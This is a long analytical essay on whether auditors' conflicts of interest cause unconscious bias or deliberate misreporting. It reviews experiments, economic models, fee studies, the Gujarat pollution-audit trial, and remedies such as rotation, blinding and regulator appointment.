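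Moore and colleagues compare these admissions with how far the agents were from the professors' figure. They make a small error by putting sellers' agents in the second experiment $2.9 million above the professors, since $17.6 million minus $14 million is $3.6 million. The gap between the two sides is a safer comparison, because it does not depend on the professors being right. Agents could not report a bias of more than $3 million in either direction, which may have lowered the estimates a little, but the averages were far below that limit.

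The agents were also poor judges of their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57 percent bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 percent were. Their decisions about whether to bet were not significantly better than random.

These results only partly fit the description of the bias as unconscious. In their 2006 restatement of the argument, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues held that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The agents in the 2010 study knew that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated by how much. They may have realized even this only when asked. The researchers asked how far the role had biased them after they had given their private valuations, and an agent who had noticed nothing while reading the file might reasonably infer from the question that there must have been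 some effect.

The evidence about professionals is less direct. Moore and colleagues did not ask their auditors these questions, and Blay inferred a lack of awareness from the pattern of the managers' choices. Murrie told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*, that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". Medical Xpress' *Forensic experts may be biased by the side that retains them* (2013) quotes him as saying that bias had left the experts "less objective than they thought". These are a researcher's comments, not measurements of what the experts believed about themselves. A review of research on forensic evaluation, *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation*, describes a "blind spot" among forensic experts, who tend to recognise bias in others but not in themselves. The students in the accident experiments similarly expected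 only their opponents to be biased.

Partial awareness of bias may be little help to an auditor who wants to be fair. Sellers' agents in the second experiment valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and typically attributed $0.89 million of their valuation to their role. Subtracting that amount would leave $16.7 million, still well above what the professors thought the company was worth. An agent who made this correction might then feel more confident of being impartial.

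## Economic models in which the auditor chooses whether to misreport

The agents who valued E-Settle knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Economists have often modelled an auditor without this bias. He reads the evidence correctly, weighs what he would gain by pleasing the client against what he might lose if the truth came out, and approves false accounts when he expects to come out ahead. If most bad audits happen this way, regulators can prevent them by making the potential loss large enough.

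### The auditor as a self-interested agent

*Auditor Independence* (Antle, 1984) uses an agency model, in which people act on someone else's behalf but have interests of their own. A company's owner relies on a manager to run it and on an auditor to check the manager's reports. The auditor is as self-interested as the manager, so the two might collude against the owner.

A manager and an auditor can both misreport without communicating. Suppose the owner pays both of them a bonus if their profit figures agree and fines both if the figures differ. The auditor then does best to report whatever figure he expects from the manager, whether honest or inflated. The manager prefers that they both report the inflated figure. Agreeing on the honest figure and agreeing on the inflated one are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person can gain by changing only his own choice.

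*Maintaining Auditor Independence*, a reply to Antle's model, describes a simple contract that prevents collusion between the manager and the auditor. It works so long as each avoids any option that is worse for them whatever the other does, and expects the other to do the same. The owner can then get as close as she likes to the profit she would earn if she could count on both to choose the equilibrium she wants. According to the paper, this theoretical result makes it more believable that real institutions, such as the courts, can keep auditors independent.

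That inference depends on the auditor knowing the truth. A well-designed contract can induce him to report what he believes, but if he has come to believe the inflated figure, he will report it sincerely.

### Many clients and a reputation to lose

In *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (1997), Antle, Griffin and colleagues examined large accounting firms that have many clients and sell several services. They wrote it for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which was then proposing a new framework for independence rules. The reasoning of Bazerman and his co-authors implies that economists who write for the auditors' professional body have a stake in finding auditors independent, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

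Antle and colleagues describe auditors who gather information, update their beliefs and then make decisions that depend on their incentives. Incentives affect the decision but not the beliefs, whereas in the psychological argument they affect the beliefs themselves. Antle and colleagues allow that managers may misstate accounts "consciously or unconsciously", but they do not consider the same possibility for auditors.

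The main argument for auditor independence in these models is that a firm with many clients risks the revenue from all the others if it gives up its independence for one. An auditor with only one client has no other revenue to protect, so the threat of dismissal gives that client power over it. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each worth 100 in future profit, and exposure for approving one client's false accounts would drive away 5 percent of the others. The firm would risk losing 495 to keep 100, not counting any lawsuit, so approving the accounts would be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about one in five.

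The six biggest American audit firms had large sums at stake. They earned more than $6 billion from audits in 1996, and their partners had over $3.5 billion of their own capital invested. Judgments, settlements and legal defence cost these firms $1.08 billion in 1993, or 19.4 percent of their accounting and auditing revenue (11.9 percent after insurance). Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh largest firm, went bankrupt in 1990, partly because of such costs. Antle and colleagues also point out that 94 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange published audited accounts before federal law required it, so many companies evidently thought a credible audit was worth paying for.

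Reputation is a weaker safeguard against a bias that nobody notices than against deliberate misreporting. Antle and colleagues find it hard to imagine any but a corrupt board hiring an auditor who isn't independent, but an honest board can't avoid such an auditor if he seems independent to everyone, including himself. A firm also loses clients mainly when it looks worse than its rivals. If all the large firms favor their clients about equally, investors have no better firm to turn to, and none of the firms loses business because of the bias.

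The incentives of the partner who signs the report may also differ from his firm's. In 1992, awards and settlements cost the average partner in the six largest firms $186,000, compared with average earnings of $212,000. Antle and colleagues call the influence of such losses overwhelming. But partners share the losses, so most of what each one pays is for other partners' audits. If 1,000 partners split a $50 million loss equally, the partner who caused it pays $50,000, and approving the accounts may have saved his job. Antle and colleagues concede that an individual accountant may make the wrong trade-off because his misconduct harms his colleagues. They leave this problem largely to the firms' internal controls, and admit that it is hard to tell directly whether the monitoring is sufficient.

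### A decision rule with a biased belief

The economists' account can be reduced to a simple rule. The auditor approves the accounts if

*R* > *q* × *P*

where *R* is the value to him of keeping the client, *q* is the probability he assigns to the accounts being misstated, and *P* is the expected penalty if they are. The expected penalty is the loss from being found out multiplied by the chance of being found out. The rule assumes that refusal costs him the client, although a real client may give way instead. It also ignores present bias, which would make *P* count for less.

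*R* is smaller than the fee, because an auditor who loses a client also avoids the cost of doing the work. Habib (2012), in *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, traces this point to a 1981 theory by Linda DeAngelo. A new auditor would have to learn the client's business, and the client would bear the cost of switching, so the existing auditor can charge more than his own costs. DeAngelo called this surplus a quasi-rent and argued that the prospect of it weakens the auditor's incentive to be independent.

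The rule treats *q* as an accurate reading of the evidence, but it can also be applied to a biased one. Let *R* be 100. In the invented file on the doubtful debt, an unbiased auditor put the probability of a misstatement at 87 percent, and one who counted the adverse evidence at half strength put it at 57 percent. An auditor who counted only the two favourable items would put it at 20 percent.

| Belief that the accounts are misstated | The auditor refuses once *P* exceeds | Loss needed if one false approval in four comes to light |
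|---|---|---|
| 87% | 115 | 459 |
| 57% (56.5% before rounding) | 177 | 708 |
| 20% | 500 | 2,000 |

Penalties can still deter a biased auditor from misreporting, but they must be larger. The necessary penalty rises by 54 percent if the auditor gives adverse evidence half its proper weight, and more than fourfold if the auditor ignores that evidence.

All of these auditors are fairly cynical, however. An unbiased auditor who faces an expected penalty of 115 will sign accounts that he thinks are 85 percent likely to be wrong. The honest auditor whom Bazerman and his co-authors had in mind would not sign at 85 percent, or even at 57, however much the client was worth. Suppose he signs only when he puts the chance of a misstatement below 5 percent. The client's business can then influence him only by changing his belief. If an unbiased auditor would put the chance at 8 percent for another file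 and he puts it at 4, he signs in good faith, and only an expected penalty above 2,500 would stop him.

A penalty of that size would also make an unbiased auditor refuse any client whose accounts he thought more than 4 percent likely to be wrong, including many whose accounts were sound. Bias could still change his decision. If an unbiased reading put the chance of error at 5 percent and a biased one put it at 2.5, he would refuse the client without the bias and accept with it. Raising the penalty changes which audits a given bias can affect, but some cases will always be close enough to the threshold for the bias to change the decision.

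### What would make penalties useless

Even so, 2,500 is finite. To show that sanctions cannot work, Bazerman and his co-authors also need the premise that the bias either grows with the penalty or drives the auditor's belief almost to zero.

The bias might grow with the penalty if the auditor approved similar accounts last year, because a heavier penalty would give him more to fear from finding them misstated. Suppose that doubling the expected penalty *P* from 150 to 300 also halves *q*, his belief that the accounts are misstated, from 60 percent to 30. The product of *P* and *q* stays at 90, and he approves in both cases. In general, raising *P* achieves nothing if *q* shrinks by at least the same factor.

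An auditor would put the probability of a misstatement close to zero only if he were very trusting or the file were long. With ten favourable items instead of two, an auditor who ignored all the adverse evidence would put the odds of a misstatement at 1:1,024. Stopping him would take an expected penalty of about 102,500, more than a thousand times the value of the client.

The 1997 article does not establish either possibility. Bazerman and colleagues write that bias is "commensurate with the judge's self-interest", which implies that it grows with the stakes. But avoiding the penalty is also in the auditor's self-interest. Before he has signed anything, a heavier penalty gives him more reason to want to find fault with the accounts, so the premise could be used as easily to argue for sanctions as against them.

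The experimental evidence on this question is limited, but it points the same way. In Blay's study, the threat of a lawsuit made audit managers read the evidence more severely, so in the rule's terms it raised both *q* and *P*. Changing how the E-Settle agents earned their few dollars did not significantly change their private valuations. Kunda found that people need a defensible case for what they believe, which also makes beliefs near zero unlikely when the adverse evidence is plain.

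None of these experiments involved an auditor with a past approval to defend, the kind most likely to become more biased as the penalty rises. To test this, researchers could have half the participants approve a doubtful figure in one round, raise the penalty in several steps in the next, and pay everyone for accurate private estimates. If the private estimates of those who had approved the figure became more favorable as the penalty rose, that would support the claim that sanctions cannot work.

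### Where the two accounts predict different results

| Change | If auditors knowingly choose to misreport | If auditors' judgment is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalties | Fewer false approvals; private beliefs stay accurate | Fewer false approvals, but the penalty must be larger; no improvement if the bias grows as fast as the penalty |
| Larger fees | More false approvals; private beliefs stay accurate | More false approvals if the bias grows with the stakes, and rosier private beliefs |
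| Vaguer standards | More false approvals, because misconduct is harder to prove | More false approvals, because a favourable reading is easier to believe |
| Payment for private accuracy | Private estimates are accurate, even if the public report is false | Private estimates still favour the client |
| Removal of the client's power to appoint | False approvals made to keep the client stop | Bias falls, but some may remain from friendship, past decisions or taking the client's side |

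Approvals alone rarely distinguish deliberate misreporting from unconscious bias. Both explanations predict more false approvals when fees rise or standards become vaguer, and fewer when penalties rise.

Paying people for accurate private judgments is the most informative of these changes, because it gives a deliberate misreporter a reason to reveal what he believes. The accident and E-Settle experiments used such payments and still found a bias, but their participants were students and members of the public, not auditors. The experiments show that judgment can be biased without any intention to deceive, but they don't show how many real audit failures this bias causes.

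Taking away the client's power to appoint its auditor would help show how much of the bias depends on that power. If auditors appointed by a regulator still valued doubtful debts too highly, fear of losing the client could not be the reason. But they might be taking bribes, so the regulator would still need to know what they privately believed.

### Do high consulting fees go with worse audits?

Researchers can test one of these predictions on real companies. A client that also buys consulting is worth more to its auditor, so under both accounts its audits should be worse, unless knowledge from the consulting work improves the audit enough to compensate.

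Antle and colleagues looked for harm from consulting in an insurance broker's records of 610 claims against the six largest firms. Only three included an allegation that consulting had impaired the auditor's independence. The firms' insurers, who had money at stake, also did not treat consulting as a risk when they set their prices. These findings are reasonable grounds for doubting that consulting caused many lawsuits. They are less informative about bias, since investors can hardly sue over an influence that neither they nor the auditor has noticed.

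Antle and colleagues also observed that consulting fees more than doubled in real terms between the 1990–91 and 1995–96 insurance years, from $2.3 billion to $5.3 billion, while yearly claims fell from 203 to 109. This is weak evidence because many other things affect the number of lawsuits, and the broker believed firms might have stopped reporting small settlements after 1993.

The argument resumed in 2000, when the SEC tried to stop auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Palmrose and Saul (2001), in *The Push for Auditor Independence*, objected that the SEC had no evidence of harm. Both had served on a panel that reviewed a large sample of audits and found no such evidence. It concluded that consulting and other extra services had made the audit more effective in about a quarter of the engagements that included them. Palmrose held a professorship named after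 PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the firms the rule would have affected. The SEC conceded the lack of evidence but replied that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". After heavy opposition, it settled for narrower restrictions and required companies to publish what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

The published fees gave researchers data they had lacked. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared these fees with two signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One was a small earnings surprise, meaning that a company's profit was close to analysts' forecasts. The other was large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that does not correspond to cash received or paid during the year, such as a sale on credit, and researchers call them discretionary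 when a statistical model of normal business cannot explain them. Both signs were more common at companies that paid more for non-audit services, and less common at those that paid more for the audit itself.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these findings. When they adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, the results changed. The adjustment matters because a fast-growing company may have unusual accruals for ordinary reasons and may also buy a lot of consulting. They also found no significant link between auditors' fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. They concluded that the 2002 results depended on research design choices, and that there was no systematic evidence that auditors compromised their independence.

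Habib counts at least three papers that challenged Frankel and colleagues. He also quotes Jere Francis, another accounting researcher, who suspected that the study had upset the accounting establishment. Francis observed that leading journals rarely publish replications or studies that find nothing, but did so on this subject. A count of published papers usually overstates the evidence for an effect, because journals favour positive results, but here it could understate it.

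Habib combined the available studies and found that higher fees for non-audit services were associated with worse financial reporting. The correlation was only 0.02, so fees account for 0.04 percent of the variation in reporting quality. Habib attributes the low figure to researchers using very different measures of quality. Some individual measures did point to harm, including fewer warnings that a company might not survive.

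The fee data are also flawed. Palmrose and Saul complained that the category for "all other" fees combined consulting with tax advice and audit-like work, such as checking employee benefit plans. Frankel and colleagues also measured non-audit services as a share of each client's total fees, which Habib notes is a poor measure of financial dependence. The share is 50% for a client that pays $1 million for its audit and $1 million for consulting, and 75% for one that pays $100,000 and $300,000, but the auditor has far more to lose if the first client leaves. Even total fees only approximate *R*, because they include the cost of the work. Such errors tend to hide a real effect, so a correlation of 0.02 does not prove that consulting is harmless.

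More recent work has found clearer signs of harm. In *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, Biswas, Griffin and Lont (2024) grouped companies to reduce measurement error. Around the passage of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, higher non-audit fees were associated with fewer warnings that a company might not survive. Later trends in these warnings and in corrected accounts were consistent with better audits. Griffin had co-written the 1997 analysis that found no evidence of such a threat, so he is unlikely to have been looking for this result. The apparent improvement is harder to interpret because the act restricted consulting, created the PCAOB and changed who hired the auditor all at once.

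Consulting may also damage audits without giving the auditor any reason to please a particular client. Mendoza College of Business' *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* describes research on corrected accounts from 2005 to 2015, with 29,502 observations. The researchers concluded that when an audit office emphasizes consulting too much, its audits can suffer, even for clients that buy no consulting. Other clients' consulting purchases don't make such a client more valuable to the auditor, so neither greed nor a wish to keep the client's consulting business explains the harm. The office may have given its best people and most of its attention to other work.

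Even a large and undisputed link between consulting fees and bad audits would not show whether auditors had misreported deliberately. Suppose that *P* is 150 and an unbiased auditor believes that the accounts are 87 percent likely to be wrong, so approving them carries an expected loss of 131. He refuses when the client is worth 100 to him, but knowingly approves the false accounts when a consulting contract raises that value to 140. At another company, an honest auditor reads a less damning file after his firm wins a similar contract. He interprets the file more kindly than he otherwise would, putting the chance of a misstatement at 4 percent instead of 8, and signs in good faith. If both sets of accounts turn out to be false, the public records in both cases will show a consulting contract followed by a clean opinion that was wrong.

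Habib makes the same point about research on company records. Economists who use them assume that auditors compromise their independence intentionally to enrich themselves, and psychologists assume that they do so unconsciously, but both expect the same effect. He adds that independence in fact is virtually impossible to prove because only the auditors could know whether they had compromised it, although if Bazerman and his co-authors are right, the auditors often do not know either.

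## Which remedies reach a bias that auditors do not notice

A regulator can stop deliberate misreporting by making lies unprofitable or easy to expose. An unconsciously biased auditor believes his own report, so a remedy has to change what he hopes to find, what he sees before he makes up his mind, or how hard he questions his first reading. Warning people about the bias and paying them for accuracy did not do this in the accident experiments.

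### Taking the choice of auditor away from the client

If the auditor's stake comes from the client's power to hire, pay and dismiss him, the most direct remedy is to give that power to someone else. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In every other audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

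Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. Each plant chose its auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). Textile plants were the most common kind in the trial, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees. Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

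The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
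- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of the plants still under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not expect this. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

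| | Plant chose and paid | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particles in smoke that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of the same pollutant that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found 59 percent of readings above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants, though the cluster of readings just under the limit did not disappear. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so the improvement was not just a result of better auditors moving to the new scheme.

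Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions, which were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audit visits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant slightly exceeded a limit, but it did so more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants far above the limit therefore faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly.

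The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They also think that some would fail alone. If nobody re-measured the readings, a plant could add a bribe to the auditor's central fee. Even with re-measurement, an auditor who needed plants to rehire him would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

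### What Gujarat can tell us about honest auditors

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was almost certainly deliberate. The usual price of an audit did not cover the cost of taking the samples, which suggests that auditors often made up readings. Auditors also reported some plants as only just compliant when engineers had measured them as very clean. Writing down a safe number without measuring anything would produce this error, whereas an auditor who unconsciously favours a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier.

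The effect of accuracy pay is consistent with auditors knowingly misreporting. When the pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants. An auditor who knows the true reading, or knows that he never took one, can respond to the payment by reporting honestly, whereas participants in the accident experiments could not because they already believed their guesses were fair. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the pay, so something else may have changed that season. Some auditors may also have measured more carefully instead of lying less.

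Duflo and colleagues present the trial partly as a test of the 1997 argument against client-paid audits, asking whether an auditor's ties to a client are "impervious" to changes in the market that reward truthful reporting. Bazerman and his co-authors held only that impartiality is impossible while the client chooses and pays the auditor. The trial removed both powers, so its result does not contradict them. It does not confirm their diagnosis either, because most of the misreporting it prevented was of the kind they thought less important.

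Of the remedies in the package, re-measurement could most obviously help an honest auditor, because it reveals an error whatever caused it. Before the second year began, the researchers applied their accuracy formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, so an auditor who had unknowingly been reading too low could have found out. Financial auditors rarely get such feedback. No instrument can measure what a doubtful debt is worth, and a second auditor can only offer another opinion, which may be biased in the same direction if the same client hired him.

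The 2010 experiment with Big Four auditors gives better evidence that a change of employer can affect professional judgment, because the facts they judged were ambiguous and nobody could save money by skipping the work. The gap between auditors working for the company and those working for an investor was small and its size uncertain, but it is closer to what this remedy might achieve among honest auditors than the 80 percent reduction in Gujarat.

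### Who should choose instead

Investors are an obvious alternative to managers for hiring auditors, because they rely on the accounts. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) ran laboratory markets with different rules about who hired and fired the auditor. Their results favoured moving that power from managers to investors. They could count violations of independence directly, which researchers studying real audits cannot do. But violations that can be counted directly are more likely to be knowing misstatements than slanted readings of ambiguous evidence.

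Investors also have conflicting interests. A shareholder who plans to sell next month gains if the wholesaler's accounts overstate the value of the doubtful debt, and the buyer loses. Auditors chosen by current shareholders would have less reason to please the finance director, but they might still know which figure those shareholders preferred.

A regulator has less to gain from a high share price. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* describes an experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China, in which independence improved when a regulator appointed the auditor. *Inherent Conflicts Of Interest In The Accounting Profession* (Clements, Neill and Stovall, 2012) mentions two versions. A government agency could assign and pay auditors, or the stock exchanges could pay them and recover the cost through the fees listed companies already owe. If an exchange paid but the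 company still chose the auditor, the auditor would have the same reason to please the company. Exchanges also compete for listings, so they may not want a reputation for harsh audits.

Company managers may keep their influence over auditors even after losing the formal power to hire them. An audit manager at one of the Big Four firms told Clements and colleagues that company managers still had considerable influence over auditors' hiring and fees, although the law gives those decisions to a committee of the board. Managers questioned the fees and sometimes contested them. He added that auditors tend to see whoever they deal with most as their client, which for a junior auditor means the company's accounting staff. This is one man's experience, but it fits the evidence that people side with those they work with. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still work with the same staff every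 day.

Factory audits provide evidence from real work on a much larger scale. Big retailers and brands require their suppliers to meet standards on safety and working conditions, and private auditors check whether they do. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and also when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before.

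These factories were not randomly assigned to pay for their own audits, so those that paid may have been better run. A factory may also have corrected its faults before an auditor returned. Without a second measurement of conditions, we cannot tell whether a short list of violations reflects a lenient auditor or a safe factory. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look mainly where they found problems last time, and that they may grow too friendly with managers. An auditor who looks in the wrong place can miss violations without wanting to favour the factory. A new auditor might find them even if he wanted the contract just as much.

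In the same audits, factory audit teams with less training reported fewer violations, which is evidence against Bazerman and Loewenstein's dismissal of better training. Training may not make auditors more impartial, but it can teach them to recognise a blocked fire exit or a false timesheet, and a violation they have recognised is harder to explain away.

### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure does not change the auditor's incentives but leaves readers to allow for them. In 1978, the SEC began requiring companies to disclose other services they bought from their auditor if these cost at least 3 percent of the audit fee. It dropped the rule four years later because it thought investors made too little use of the information, then brought disclosure back as part of its 2000 compromise.

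A reader who knows about a conflict still has to guess how large the bias is. Suppose the doubtful debt is worth $1 million and the accounts show it at $1.6 million. A reader who learns of the conflict takes off $300,000 and arrives at $1.3 million, which is closer but still too high. If disclosure also leads the auditor to accept the full $2 million, the same reader arrives at $1.7 million, which is further from the true value than the $1.6 million he would have believed without disclosure.

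Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants who saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance guessed how much money it held, with advice from people who had examined it closely. In some conditions, the advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and they gave even higher figures when they knew that this incentive would be disclosed. The guessers did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off than without disclosure. Moore and colleagues cited the result in 2006 as a reason not to rely on disclosure, and added that advice sways people even when they know it is meant to manipulate them and try to resist it.

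The advisers in the experiment may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt that people who had been warned could look after themselves. An adviser who exaggerates to offset a discount does so knowingly, so the result is mainly about deliberate misreporting. It suggests that disclosure could weaken the conscience that keeps some auditors from lying, but it does not show that disclosure biases what an honest auditor privately believes.

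Advisers in that experiment could not turn down the conflict. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Similarly, a company that has to publish what it pays its auditor for consulting may decide to buy the consulting elsewhere. Neither the company nor the auditor can avoid the audit fee itself. Disclosure can therefore help remove optional conflicts, but it does not reduce the auditor's bias where a conflict remains.

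### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

People think differently when they expect to have to justify their judgments, but not always better. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that the effect depends a lot on whether people know which answer their audience prefers. If they do, they tend to move towards that answer, since agreement is the easiest way to gain approval. If they don't, they have to imagine the objections that various people might raise, so they examine their own reasoning more critically.

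Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to improve thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their answer. People who learn about the audience only after making up their minds use the extra thought to defend their decision.

An auditor's ordinary work meets few of these conditions. He knows that the finance director wants the debt at $2 million. Moore and colleagues observe that his superiors may have clear wishes too, since partners like to bill as many hours as they can. A court might ask how he reached his opinion, but only years later and only if something has gone badly wrong, when he has every reason to defend himself.

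A reviewer from another office could come much closer. Suppose the auditor knows before he starts that someone he respects, and whose opinion of the debt he can't guess, will ask him how he valued it. He would then have to consider from the start how to explain the missed instalments and why he trusts the bank's letter. The reviewer could also ask him for the strongest evidence against the client's figure, much as disputants in one accident experiment were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case. Asking good questions about his method is fairer than waiting to see whether the chain pays, because a careless estimate can turn out more accurate than a careful one.

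This remedy acts on how the auditor reasons, so it could reduce a bias he never notices. It is less effective against deliberate misreporting. An auditor who knows the debt is bad can prepare a plausible defence in advance, so to expose him the reviewer must check facts as well as arguments, for example by phoning the chain's other suppliers.

After two or three reviews, auditors will probably also have learned whether the reviewer is strict or lenient, and they may begin to write to suit him, as they now write to suit the client. A firm could prevent this by choosing reviewers at random. Reviewers would also need enough authority to prevail over a partner, which Andersen's internal experts lacked when the firm overruled them on Enron. Moore and colleagues propose that the law protect such groups.

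### Hiding the client's wishes

Blinding goes further than choosing an audience whose views are unknown. It hides from the person making the judgment which party hired him or which result that party wants, so he can't favour that party, deliberately or unconsciously.

Earlier results suggest that blinding might reduce bias. In the accident experiments, students were less biased if they read the file before learning which side they were on. The forensic experts in the 2013 study could not have scored offenders to suit their side if the researchers had not told them which side it was.

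Christopher Robertson, a law professor, proposed in *Blind Expertise* (2010) that litigants should hire experts through an intermediary, who would pick the expert and pass on the file without saying who is paying. An expert who wanted to slant his opinion for money would not know which side to favor. Because the intermediary chooses, a lawyer couldn't shop for an expert known to agree with him. The proposal would thus work against deliberate misreporting, unconscious bias and biased selection.

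Hiding information about the client is hard for a whole audit, since an auditor cannot spend weeks at the wholesaler's offices without knowing whose accounts he is checking. But an audit firm could do it for a single difficult question, such as the value of the doubtful debt. A colleague elsewhere in the firm could value the debt from a file that leaves out the wholesaler's name, the size of the account and the figure in the draft accounts.

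That colleague could still guess which answer the client prefers, because audit clients usually want the larger profit. An expert in a lawsuit who does not know who hired him cannot make the same guess. Hiding the client's name would mostly remove the influence of friendship and of the fear of losing that client. To hide the preferred answer as well, the firm would have to mix in files where the client wants a low value, such as a company that wants to write off as much as possible in one bad year.

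### Estimating before seeing the client's figure

A simpler safeguard is for the auditor to make his own estimate before he sees the client's. Moore and colleagues explain in their 2010 paper why a first figure is so influential. Someone who sees a number briefly considers whether it might be right and thinks of reasons in its favour. He then recalls those reasons more easily when he makes his own estimate, without noticing that the number prompted them. An auditor who opens the draft accounts and sees the debt valued at $2 million will therefore think first of reasons the chain might pay.

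If the auditor had already written down $1.2 million, he would have to explain changing that figure by $800,000. His wish to be consistent would then work against the client's figure instead of for it. The note would also help against deliberate misreporting, because a later inspector could ask the auditor why he changed his mind.

Among other reforms, Moore and colleagues recommended in 2006 that auditors make independent assessments instead of ratifying the client's accounting. But in an experiment with auditors that three of the four researchers published in 2010, it made no significant difference whether auditors made their own assessment before or after judging the client's accounting.

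That test was weak, but there is also good reason to expect only a modest effect. Writing an estimate first keeps the client's number from influencing the auditor, but his wish to keep the client can still bias him. If he knows that the wholesaler hopes for a high value, his $1.2 million estimate may be too high. The remedy takes so little effort that it is worth adopting anyway, as long as nobody treats the early estimate as proof of impartiality.

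### Compulsory rotation

Requiring companies to change audit firms every few years could address several causes of bias. A new auditor has no friends at the client and no past approval of its accounts to defend. An outgoing auditor in the final year has no future fees from the client to protect. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that rotation should bring in a different firm, not just a new partner from the same one, and that the client should be unable to dismiss the auditor during a fixed term of perhaps five years.

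The studies of tenure described earlier mostly compare companies that kept their auditors with companies that chose to replace them. Countries that make rotation compulsory offer a fairer comparison, because companies there cannot choose when to change auditors. Italy long limited audit firms to three consecutive three-year terms with a company. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), found that auditors were more conservative in the third term, when they could no longer hope for reappointment, than in the first two.

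Both economists and psychologists would predict this if the prospect of future fees matters. But an auditor also knows the client best in his third term, so some of the change may come from experience. Either way, the audits were most conservative just before the law required the auditor to leave.

South Korea required auditor rotation from 2006 to 2010. Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett reported in 2014 that audit quality did not change significantly and fees rose. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that research on compulsory rotation is mixed. But they think the fear of losing expertise is exaggerated, and add that an auditor who must find new clients every few years will care more about his reputation.

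Whether an auditor's reputation encourages accurate reporting depends on what kind of audit clients want. Gujarat's rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, at least on paper, but reporting was still largely false. Duflo and colleagues explain that an auditor there could profit from a reputation for leniency because it would win him work at other plants. As long as clients choose the next auditor, rotation does not remove this motive and is a weak remedy for deliberate misreporting.

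Some regulators also hope that rotation will reassure the public. In *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors expected about the same independence whether the company changed its audit firm or just the partner. They had more confidence in the auditor when the company had a strong audit committee.

### Remove the conflict, or wait for more evidence?

In 2000, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC that the only solution was to eliminate auditors' conflicts of interest. They agreed that separating audit firms from their consulting businesses helped, but objected that companies would still hire and fire their auditors. Their opening example illustrated unconscious bias poorly. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had held shares in companies that the firm audited, which a clear rule forbade, and few had sold them even after a warning that regulators would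 check. The partners had not been misled by ambiguous evidence, so sanctions were a reasonable response.

The demand had softened by 2006, when Moore and colleagues wrote that eliminating conflicts of interest throughout a complex society would be prohibitively costly. They offered two ways to reduce them in auditing. One would let clients keep paying for audits but add five rules. It would require independent assessments and a fixed term followed by a change of firm. It would also bar auditors from selling other services, bar anyone who took part in an audit from taking a job with the client, and have the board's audit committee choose the auditor.

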